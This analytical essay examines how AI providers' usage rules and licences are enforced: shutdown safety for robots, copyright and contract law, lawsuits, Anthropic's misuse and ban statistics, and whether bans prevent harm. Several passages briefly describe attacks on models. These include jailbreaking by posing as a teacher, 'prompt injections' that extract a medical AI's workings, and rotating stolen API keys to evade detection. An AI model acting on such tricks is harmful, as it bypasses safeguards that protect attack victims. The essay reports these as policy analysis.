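The audit was short, since the toys were back on sale about ten days after the suspension. Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* reports that the company claimed to have strengthened its protections for children. Ten days is enough to change the model's instructions and add a filter, but not much time to check a range of talking toys, particularly when customers can choose among several models and a child can talk to a toy for an hour.

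AFP found the bear on FoloToy's website, still priced at $99 (eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*). PIRG's original results are weak evidence about the revised bear, which had different safeguards and possibly a different model. No independent test of that version seems to have had comparable coverage, so parents had to rely mainly on the company's assurance.

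Suspending sales also did nothing about bears already sold. Their owners could still have selected another company's model and kept the toys working. To protect these owners, FoloToy would have had to switch off or repair every model on its servers and tell parents why.

### The danger of switching a machine off

A robot that suddenly loses power can injure someone. Spot has to balance to stay upright, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting motor power abruptly makes the robot drop. It encourages developers to use a command that makes Spot sit down first. If Spot were climbing a staircase behind a worker, an immediate cut could make it fall, while a command to sit might still leave it blocking the stairs.

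Boston Dynamics offers different kinds of emergency stop, including one that cuts power at once and another that makes the robot halt, sit and then cut power. The immediate cut is better when an arm is crushing someone's hand, because delay worsens the injury, while the gradual stop is better when the main danger is the robot falling. The company can disable "some or all" functions, so it could block new tasks while leaving the robot able to sit, but the sale terms don't commit it to doing so.

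Care devices make the problem harder. Suppose a hospital uses a robotic hoist to move patients, and the maker disables it over an unpaid licence or a suspected breach. The hoist could leave a patient hanging in the air if it stops with its brakes on, and would drop the patient if it releases its grip. Disabling a robot that reminds someone to take heart medicine poses a less obvious risk, since the person may not notice a missing reminder.

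A maker can reduce these risks by requiring permission to start a new task but not to finish the current one safely. The hoist could block new lifts but still lower the patient it is holding, even without an internet connection. The reminder robot could warn the patient and a carer several days before its service ends. Anthropic similarly requires machines to stop or hold a safe state when they lose contact with Claude, although stopping may not be safe for a hoist that is holding a patient.

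A week's notice before a shutdown is sensible for a hospital, but it would give a dangerous customer, such as someone who has mounted a gun on a robot dog, more time to hurt people. Even with a dangerous customer, the maker needs to know where the robot is and what it is doing before shutting it down, because a heavy machine that collapses in a crowd can hurt the people the maker is trying to protect.

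### App stores for robots

In December 2025, Unitree began a public test of a store where customers can install movements that other people have made for its humanoid robots. Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*, lists a library of actions, a collection of datasets, a user area and a developer centre. eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) reports that users can upload trained models for dances, martial arts or manual work, and that others can install them with one click. AgiBot, another Chinese maker, had unveiled a similar platform called Link Craft in October 2025.

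The store, UniStore, opened officially on 7 May 2026. According to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026), it worked with Unitree's G1 humanoid and offered actions including dancing, boxing and striding. The robot had to be running a minimum version of its system software.

Unitree's review process for these actions is unclear. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* notes that the Digitimes report on the launch didn't describe any review procedures or simulation requirements. Unitree may check uploads before listing them, but accounts of the launch don't mention a published standard comparable to Apple's guidelines. Customers can't tell from these accounts whether anyone has tried an action on a real robot, or whether Unitree can withdraw a bad one from robots that have already installed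 it.

Robot movements need a different kind of review from phone apps. A reviewer can run a boxing routine in simulation to see whether the robot falls over or strains its joints, but a routine that is harmless in an empty warehouse could be dangerous in a kitchen where a child walks up behind the robot. The store would need to state how much clear space each action requires, and preferably prevent the robot from starting when its sensors detect someone inside that space.

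Customers may also have to pay for repairs when a downloaded movement damages their robot. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* exclude damage that users cause by running their own programs in developer mode, for example by making the robot hit a sharp object or driving a motor past its joint limit. They also exclude damage from compatibility problems with third-party products. A customer who installs a stranger's dance with one click has not written a program, but Unitree could still argue that the dance was a third-party product and refuse to pay for the repair.

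## Whether the terms would hold up in court

Providers can close accounts without a court order, but they need a court to award damages (compensation for a loss) or issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it).

A dispute between two American companies shows how the power to withdraw access puts the burden of getting it restored on the customer. Fastcase licensed data to Alexi, then accused it of breaching the licence by using the data for a generative AI product. Alexi denied any breach, but Fastcase did not have to prove one before ending the licence. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Fastcase terminated the licence and sued, and that Alexi asked the court on 10 December 2025 for an emergency order restoring the earlier arrangement.

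Withdrawing access doesn't always stop a determined group. In a 2026 cybercrime case that did not involve AI, Microsoft revoked more than 200 digital certificates but did not stop the defendants. internetcases' *Computer Crime* explains that a federal court in New York treated this as a reason to let Microsoft seize the defendants' domain name.

Closing an account also can't recall downloaded weights or outputs that a customer has already published. Providers depend most on the courts in these two situations, where their legal claims are weakest, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025). Henderson, a computer science professor, and Lemley, a law professor, examined the claims a provider could bring under American law, starting with copyright.

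### Copyright in outputs and weights

Copyright would give providers the most power, because it applies even to people who never agreed to the terms. A company that licenses its code only for non-commercial use can sue someone who copies the code for profit, wherever that person found it. This works only for licence terms that limit the permission to copy, and other promises in a licence fall under contract law.

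A provider probably has no copyright in a model's outputs. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without human creative control, and it compares a prompt to instructions to a commissioned artist. If anyone owns rights in an output, it is probably a user who contributed enough creative work. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in outputs to their users. Anthropic does so only if the user complies with its terms, but a user who breaks them probably loses nothing, because Anthropic had no copyright to assign.

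Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably not protected by copyright either. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers, so the weights may have no human author. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights work much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) cites a similar point by Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote that weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions", whereas people also use source code to express ideas to each other.

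That point doesn't settle the question alone, because American courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. A provider could argue that downloading its weights is like copying object code wholesale. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. This distinction is good, but a court could still give more credit to the engineers' choices than they do. They also say only that weights are "likely" to be unprotectable in most cases.

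A provider has a better claim to the software that runs the model than to the model's weights. But that claim gives it little control over users, who can usually run the same weights with other software.

Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. If copyright does not protect model weights, developers cannot enforce open-weight licences by threatening to withdraw permission to copy, which is their main sanction.

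### Who has agreed to the terms

Without a copyright claim, a provider has to show that the defendant agreed to a contract. Newman and Sawicki (2026) observe in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few users read AI companies' terms and even fewer understand their legal implications. Most American courts will still enforce the terms if the user had reasonable notice of them.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforces terms that users accept by clicking a button, but not terms merely posted on a website. It considers sign-in pages that mention the terms near a button to be "somewhere in the middle".

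API providers can easily meet this standard because their customers open accounts and accept terms before getting a key. Henderson and Lemley concede that the requirements are minimal and that any company could satisfy them.

Users of open-weight models are harder to bind to an agreement. Meta and Stability AI, which makes image models, require people to accept a licence before downloading from their official pages. But other people upload copies with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one may not have agreed to any terms. Stability AI also ran a public demonstration of an image model on a page that didn't link to any terms.

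The same gap can defeat a claim over public web pages. In January 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

A contract may be unenforceable even if the defendant clearly accepted it. In the United States, state law governs contracts, but the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, which is called preemption. Preemption can block a contract claim over material that has no copyright, since a company could otherwise use a contract to recreate the protection that Congress withheld.

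Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of breaching Genius's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to control copying.

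A California judge, William Alsup, went further in 2024, in a case the social network X brought against Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He concluded that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, because X was trying to create "its own private copyright system" for posts that belonged to its users.

Under this reasoning, Henderson and Lemley expect the weakest clauses to be those against training rival models on outputs, which also restrict competition. A provider that sues over such a clause is trying to control the reuse of text it doesn't own, much as Genius did. Safety rules have a better chance. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects them from deception even if nothing is copied. Alsup suggested that privacy laws should survive preemption, and a court might treat a specific safety rule the same way. But a court that followed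 him closely could also decide that a vague rule gives the provider too much control over material that copyright leaves free.

A provider suing one of its own API customers would have several good replies. The customer pays to use a service on the provider's computers, so the provider can argue that the contract governs the service rather than the copying of a work. Courts are also less willing to override a promise to pay, which should help Anthropic enforce its customers' duty to cover third-party claims. Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so a hospital chain that had negotiated its agreement would find it harder to rely on his decision than a hobbyist who had clicked "accept".

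AI companies also have a reason not to argue too strongly that online terms are enforceable, because they collect training data from other people's websites. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) explains that website owners' bans on such collection are loosely enforced because it is often unclear when the terms are enforceable. If an AI company persuaded a court to enforce online terms broadly, website owners could use the ruling against it.

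OpenAI has benefited from preemption as a defendant. In December 2025, a New York court confirmed that copyright law overrides claims that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on a publisher's material, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). The ruling does not settle whether copyright law also overrides contract claims, because these were not contract claims.

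### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or "exceed authorized access". Companies once used it to sue people who had merely broken a website's terms. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) largely ended this. The Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access a system don't break the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

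Under that ruling, a customer who writes malware with a valid API key breaks the provider's rules but doesn't hack the provider, while someone who uses a stolen key probably does hack it. The law is less clear when a customer with a valid account tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, for example by pretending to teach a class on password cracking. Some researchers argue that this could count as unauthorised access to a blocked part of the model. Henderson and Lemley call that a stretch, because the customer has only asked a question in a form the model will answer. The argument is even weaker for an open-weight model, because its maker has already handed over every part of it.

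Another federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibits bypassing some technical locks on copyrighted works. It probably wouldn't help either, because the US Copyright Office said in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails doesn't count as bypassing a lock.

Providers can also sue for trespass to property, but in California they must show harm to the computer itself. A court allowed X to pursue such a claim against Bright Data after X alleged that data collection had caused server failures. A provider could not easily allege that one customer's harmful request had caused similar failures.

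### Lawsuits over broken AI terms

In an article first posted on 10 December 2024, Henderson and Lemley wrote that model creators had suspended accounts but that none had tried to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction (Henderson, 2024). Nine days later, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024).

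The defendants had allegedly used customers' exposed login credentials to enter the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group altered the service, resold access and told buyers how to make sexual images of celebrities. All of this broke Microsoft's terms. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

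Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) asks for damages and further orders. It relies on computer-misuse law, the DMCA, trademark law, racketeering law and two state-law claims, but does not list breach of contract. Microsoft pursued three people for unlawful access even though they did not appear to have made any content that broke its terms, which suggests that the stolen credentials mattered more to its case than the rules on images. The preliminary injunction therefore gives little guidance on how a court would treat a paying customer who breaks an acceptable use policy.

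OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers medical questions, came closer to testing its terms. In February 2025, it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports its allegation that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get around limits on non-medical use. OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway sent dozens of "prompt injections", inputs written to make the AI reveal how it worked. Its claims included breach of contract. Pathway (2025) replied that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence hadn't stated a valid claim under its terms of use.

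OpenEvidence dropped its lawsuit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled a third lawsuit, against Veracity Health, which it had accused of violating its terms of service (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Neither the withdrawal nor the settlement decided whether the terms are enforceable. Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case, arguing that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition" (Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025).

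Henderson and Lemley's claim therefore holds only if read narrowly. Microsoft was selling access to OpenAI's models and did not sue for breach of contract, and OpenEvidence may not be the kind of model creator they meant. But both companies went to court over conduct that broke their terms, and Microsoft won an injunction. OpenEvidence had filed its contract claim about four months before the article appeared in a law journal in June 2025. Both companies also alleged that the defendants had used stolen credentials, an advantage a provider would not have against an ordinary customer.

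### One breach and three possible defendants

Suppose a software firm uses a model provider's API to run a tool that writes advertisements. A client that sells diet pills uses the tool to write 300 articles under a real doctor's name without the doctor's consent. The client publishes them, and a stranger copies them onto another website. The provider's terms forbid impersonation and make the software firm responsible for everything done through its account.

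The provider is in the strongest position against the software firm. It can close the firm's account immediately and sue for breach of contract, since the firm accepted the terms and pays for the service. The firm might argue that copyright law preempts the claim, but the rule concerns impersonation rather than copying. The provider would have more trouble proving its loss. It could calculate the cost of investigating the articles, but it would struggle to value the damage to its reputation. Computer-misuse law would probably not help, because the firm used its own key.

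The pill seller agreed to the software firm's terms and perhaps never saw the provider's. If the firm included the provider's rules in its own terms, as it was required to, it can sue the seller or end the seller's access. The provider can press the firm to act by threatening to close the firm's account, but has weaker options for suing the seller itself. It might claim that the seller deliberately caused the firm to break its contract with the provider, but it would need evidence that the seller knew about that contract.

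The provider has almost no claim against the stranger, who accepted no terms and has no account to close. The provider doesn't own the articles, and copying a public web page isn't hacking. The doctor could still sue over the use of their name, and the authorities could act if the advertisements were unlawful.

If the software firm had instead run a downloaded model, the maker could have relied only on the model's licence, even against the firm.

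### California's rules on AI licences

Legislators can strengthen a private licence by requiring some of its terms. The California AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires the AI providers it covers to put hidden disclosures in the content their systems generate, so that people can identify and trace it. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the system able to include a disclosure.

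A provider that discovers that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

The Act removes some of the provider's discretion, because the provider can't overlook the change to keep a valuable customer. The Act also legally requires the licensee to stop, so the licensee's duty doesn't depend entirely on whether a court would enforce the contract.

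Henderson and Lemley argue that if nobody can enforce the licence, the requirement is a "best-effort approach" that gives people little incentive to comply. That criticism seems too strong when a licensee uses the system through the provider's servers, because the provider can cut off access within the deadline. It is more convincing for open-weight models, because revoking a licence doesn't delete a downloaded model, and a person who gets a modified copy from a stranger might not count as a licensee.

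The two professors would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. The law can be enforced against harmful uses without a provider's licence, as San Francisco's city attorney showed in 2024 by suing the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not have to show that the owners had accepted a model maker's terms.

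## Whether the rules reduce harm

A safety rule succeeds if people suffer less harm than they would have without it. Providers mostly publish records of their own actions, such as how many accounts they closed, how many requests their models refused and which criminal groups they caught. These records don't show what banned users did next.

Refusal counts are a particularly poor measure of whether the rules reduce harm. Someone who rewords a request for malware nine times and gets it on the tenth adds nine refusals to the provider's total but still has the malware. Ban counts are also hard to interpret, because a provider that closes twice as many accounts as it did last year may have better classifiers, more criminal customers or more false positives.

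### From attempts to prevented attacks

Suppose 1,000 people try to use a provider's model for a cyberattack, and all of them would succeed if the provider had no rules. The provider detects 750 of them and stops 600 in time. But 420 of those 600 then succeed with another company's model, a downloaded model or no AI at all, so the rules prevent 180 attacks.

Attacks prevented = attempts × share detected × share of detected attempts stopped × share of stopped attempts that don't succeed elsewhere

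1,000 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 180

The provider could truthfully report stopping 600 attempts, more than three times the number of attacks it prevented. If it stopped 80% of attempts instead of 60%, it would prevent 240 attacks. If it still stopped 60%, but only half of the people it stopped succeeded elsewhere, it would prevent 300. The provider has little control over the share who succeed elsewhere, which depends on its competitors and on the models anyone can download.

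Attacks also differ in how much they cost their victims. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 would each cost $1 million, and the other 980 would each cost $1,000. If all 180 prevented attacks were small, the rules would have prevented $180,000 of about $21 million in losses, or less than 1%. This could easily happen, because skilled groups are probably better at avoiding detection and finding another tool.

The calculation leaves out people who never attempt misuse because they expect to get caught, and no provider can count them. It also leaves out harm the rules cause, for example when a classifier blocks someone repairing a hospital's network.

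### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used Anthropic's own data to examine 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

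The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the activity. It therefore probably leaves out many people whom Anthropic banned before they had done much, and enforcement may have worked best in those cases. It also can't include anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. The researchers found that 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

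Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Because the researchers add these parts instead of multiplying them, someone who builds working malware can get a substantial score even if no victim is known. That is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but Guru and colleagues note that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

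The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but the damage did not necessarily rise by the same proportion. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The rules could also have contributed by discouraging casual offenders, since the people left to ban would then look more dangerous on average. The researchers did find other signs of a real change, including more use of Claude to look up accounts inside a victim's network and less use of it for phishing.

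One group received the maximum score of 100. It had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic closed the group's accounts. Closing them may have protected later targets.

Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers, which could help reduce future harm, but the study doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented.

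### What attackers had taken before Anthropic stopped them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic published the report on 10 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The cases cover cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

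Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" cases and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often people misuse Claude. The cyber cases do give a good idea of how far an attack can get before a provider ends it.

| Group | Targets | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records |
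| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte of data from one company, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data, and citizens' names and addresses |
| Russian-speaking criminal group | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | An AI vendor's API keys for several providers |
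| French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case, improved its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate, but it can't recover the stolen data. Not all of this harm was due to Claude, since some of these groups could have carried out parts of their attacks without AI.

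In one attack, a ShinyHunters affiliate started with a single stolen developer token and took full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning that gives an account seven days to stop is reasonable for a chatbot company with one bad user, but it would be useless against an attacker this fast.

Several groups also avoided the checks on new customers by stealing API keys from existing customers. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Identity checks do little against this because the keys belong to real customers who passed the checks. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but the attacker can switch to the next one, and the legitimate customer has to repair its service.

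The case of the Russian-speaking criminal group is better evidence that restricting access can work. The group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, all through other companies, and all of them failed. If that model would have made the group's attacks more effective, withholding it prevented some harm, though the group kept attacking with the models it could reach.

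Anthropic found misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in only one of these cases, which involved distillation. It says safeguards greatly reduce what its strongest models will do for attackers. That is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only a little over two months of the period. Attackers may have needed more time to learn how to use it, or may have used it without getting caught.

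### How common violations are

Case studies don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic gave investors a broader measure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. It estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

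Anthropic's revenue over those months was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), which covers an amended filing of 2 November, says that the estimate includes breaches of either the usage policies or the commercial terms.

That is much broader than harmful use. The total could include a harmless business that broke only Anthropic's rules on countries and ownership, or a company that trained a rival model on Claude's outputs, which hurts Anthropic's business but may not endanger anyone.

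The estimate also measures money from customers, not money from forbidden requests. Suppose a software company spends $10 million on Claude and 1% of that pays for its users' attempts at fraud. If Anthropic counts everything the company spent, the estimate will include $10 million for $100,000 of misuse. The estimate can also understate harm, because a customer who spends $20 planning a serious attack hardly affects the total.

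Anthropic expects the share to fall because it expanded its detection and restrictions in August and September. A lower figure would be hard to interpret, since rule-breaking customers might have changed their behaviour, left, or found better ways to hide. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic itself warned that some could return through replacement accounts. The estimate could instead rise as Anthropic discovers violations it had missed.

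The figure is more useful as evidence about incentives. Anthropic earned this money before it limited or ended the customers' access, and it told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A provider in that position has a financial reason to delay acting against a large customer, though Anthropic has also publicly committed to acting.

Other published numbers also mix different kinds of breach. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but the company can ban people for breaking its rules on supported regions as well as for dangerous uses. Fallback rates for Fable 5 cover only the requests that the classifiers flagged, which include some harmless ones and leave out some harmful ones.

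A provider could get a better estimate by having trained reviewers judge a random sample of requests, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. If the reviewers found 20 violations in 10,000 requests, the provider could estimate that 0.2% of all requests broke the rules, with a plausible range of about 0.12% to 0.31%. It could repeat this every few months with the same definitions. It would also need to report separately on rare but severe violations, which a sample of that size would probably miss. It couldn't review requests from customers whose data it doesn't keep.

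### Moving to another model

Whether bans work depends most on the share of banned users who succeed with another model, which neither of Anthropic's two studies measures. Users can switch models, however. FoloToy had others available when OpenAI cut it off, and some security consultants turned to open-weight models after classifiers blocked their work. The French-speaking hacktivist was already using different AI models to cross-check findings, so losing one would have inconvenienced the campaign but not ended it.

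An alternative may not work as well. Criminals steal Claude keys, sell them through brokers and set up fraudulent resale services, which suggests that they value access to Claude. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what customers believed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed their requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

But this market is limited evidence, because a criminal might want a Claude key even if an open-weight model could do the job equally well. Anthropic points out that a stolen key also gives an attacker free computing power and makes the activity look like the key owner's. A better test would compare the price of stolen access with the cost of renting enough computing power to run a good open-weight model. If criminals consistently paid more for Claude, they would presumably be paying for something the open-weight model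 lacked.

How much harm the rules prevent also depends on the task. Someone who wants 50 abusive messages can get them from almost any model. A group that wants an AI agent to explore an unfamiliar network for several hours, recover from errors and choose its next step needs a much more capable model. Bans probably prevent more harm in the second case, but only while the best models that people can download remain clearly worse than those that providers control.

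If a ban drives a group to a downloaded model, the group may work more slowly at first but be harder to find later, because no provider can read its requests or warn its victims.

### The limits trained into Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can try to reduce this problem by limiting what a downloadable model knows. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

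Unlike a ban in an acceptable use policy, a limit of this kind doesn't require Moonshot to identify the user, detect a forbidden request or persuade a court that anyone accepted a licence. It also applies to every copy of the model, including one that a stranger has uploaded without the licence. That matters because Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

The disadvantage is that a gap in a model's knowledge affects all users, whatever their purpose. A written rule can forbid burglary and still allow a locksmith to test a lock, but a model with missing material gives a security tester who has the owner's permission the same poorer help as a criminal. A determined user can also train a downloaded copy on the missing material, although this takes some skill and money.

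The change was also fairly small. The model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but its score of 81% was still far above its predecessor's 33%. Someone Anthropic banned in November 2026 could therefore download a much better hacking assistant than Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot's limit made the release less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but the release still probably made it easier for banned attackers to succeed elsewhere.

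### What imperfect rules can still achieve

In the hypothetical case, 420 people succeeded after the provider stopped them, but some of them would have lost time or money first. Delay can matter a lot against criminals like those Anthropic describes, who rush to exploit known weaknesses before the owners of the affected systems install a fix. If a ban delays such a group by three days, some of its targets will install the fix in the meantime, and the group will have fewer victims even though it eventually finds another model.

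This benefit is smaller when the attacker has prepared for a ban. The Russian-speaking criminal group automatically switched to its victims' keys whenever it obtained them, so closing one account might have delayed it by only a few minutes.

Monitoring can also produce leads for the police and warnings for victims. An attacker who works through a provider's servers leaves a record of targets, tools and mistakes. Anthropic identified two members of the Changsha group as undergraduates and learned that one was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. It banned the accounts of the ShinyHunters affiliates and contacted their victims. A warning can prevent harm even if the attacker moves to another model, because the victim can change its passwords and fix the weakness the attacker used.

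Gathering leads can conflict with stopping the attack. An investigator who watches an account for another week may learn who is behind it, but the attacker may rob several more organisations meanwhile. A police referral prevents harm only if someone acts on it, which is difficult when the suspect lives in a country that won't cooperate.

The rules probably have their largest effect on careless developers. A developer who overlooked a risk usually wants to keep selling the product, and if a provider threatens to cut off access, fixing the product may be cheaper than rebuilding it around another model. The maker of one undressing app tightened its settings after outside testers told it what the app could do. Criminals still want to commit the crime after losing access, so they are more likely than careless developers to cause the same harm elsewhere.

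That argument depends on the provider or someone else noticing the problem and on the developer fixing it properly. A developer under pressure may do just enough to get its access back.

### Studies that could measure the effect

Researchers could measure displacement without endangering anyone by running an experiment on a closed practice network. They might recruit 300 people with similar security skills and assign them at random to three groups. The first would use a model with no restrictions. The second would use the same model under the provider's normal rules, and could switch to any open-weight model if the model refused a request or the provider banned them. The third would have no AI. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group broke into the network, how long they took and how much data they reached.

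If the first two groups did equally well, the rules would have added little protection for that task. If the second group succeeded as often but took twice as long, the extra time would measure the delay. But the experiment could make the rules look more effective than they are, because volunteers might give up sooner than criminals do and the researchers couldn't let them buy stolen keys.

Providers could also test their rules on real customers. A provider could switch on a new classifier for randomly chosen groups of customers at different times and compare the results. If it is unsure whether a warning or a suspension works better for minor violations, it could choose between them at random. It shouldn't randomize safeguards against biological threats or attacks in progress, because the people left unprotected could suffer serious harm.

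OpenAI's pilot study of its early limit on output length is a modest precedent. But a study of violations on one platform can't tell whether people stopped breaking the rules or just left the platform. Researchers would need evidence from outside the provider, such as incident reports from victims and insurers. They could also ask several providers to compare server addresses and malware samples to see whether a group banned by one had reappeared at another.

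If rules prevented 18% of attacks, as in the hypothetical example, a study with two equal groups would need about 440 attacks in the group without the rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because the same criminals can attack dozens of organisations, so the attacks aren't independent.

When a developer suddenly withdraws a model from everyone, researchers can treat the withdrawal as a natural experiment and compare attacks before, during and after it. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to such an experiment, but the model had been public for only three days, so few attackers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available.

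## Mistaken, unexplained and uneven enforcement

A provider that screens more broadly for misuse will usually also flag more people who broke no rule. Anthropic publishes some of the few figures relevant to how often this happens, reporting every six months how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. It reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

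| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew about eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why reversals grew faster. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. One faulty classifier could also have produced a large batch of bans that the company later undid.

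The periods may not be comparable, because Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban changed. Anthropic (2025) named only breaches of its usage policy in its report on early 2025, as it had for late 2024. Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions in its report on late 2025.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

The 10.6% in the last row applies only to bans that were appealed, and Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. People who appeal also differ from those who don't. Someone who registers 5,000 accounts with a script to resell access can abandon the banned ones and register more instead of appealing. If most of the 11.4 million accounts were of this kind, the share of all bans that were wrong could be far below 10.6%.

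But legitimate users also give up without appealing. A student who loses a free account can open one with a rival company in a few minutes, so has little reason to appeal. Reviewers can also reject a good appeal. A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong, because a provider may give someone a second chance or return an account to its owner after a thief misused it.

The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans in the same period. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and won, there would be 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of the total. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which figure is closer to the true rate.

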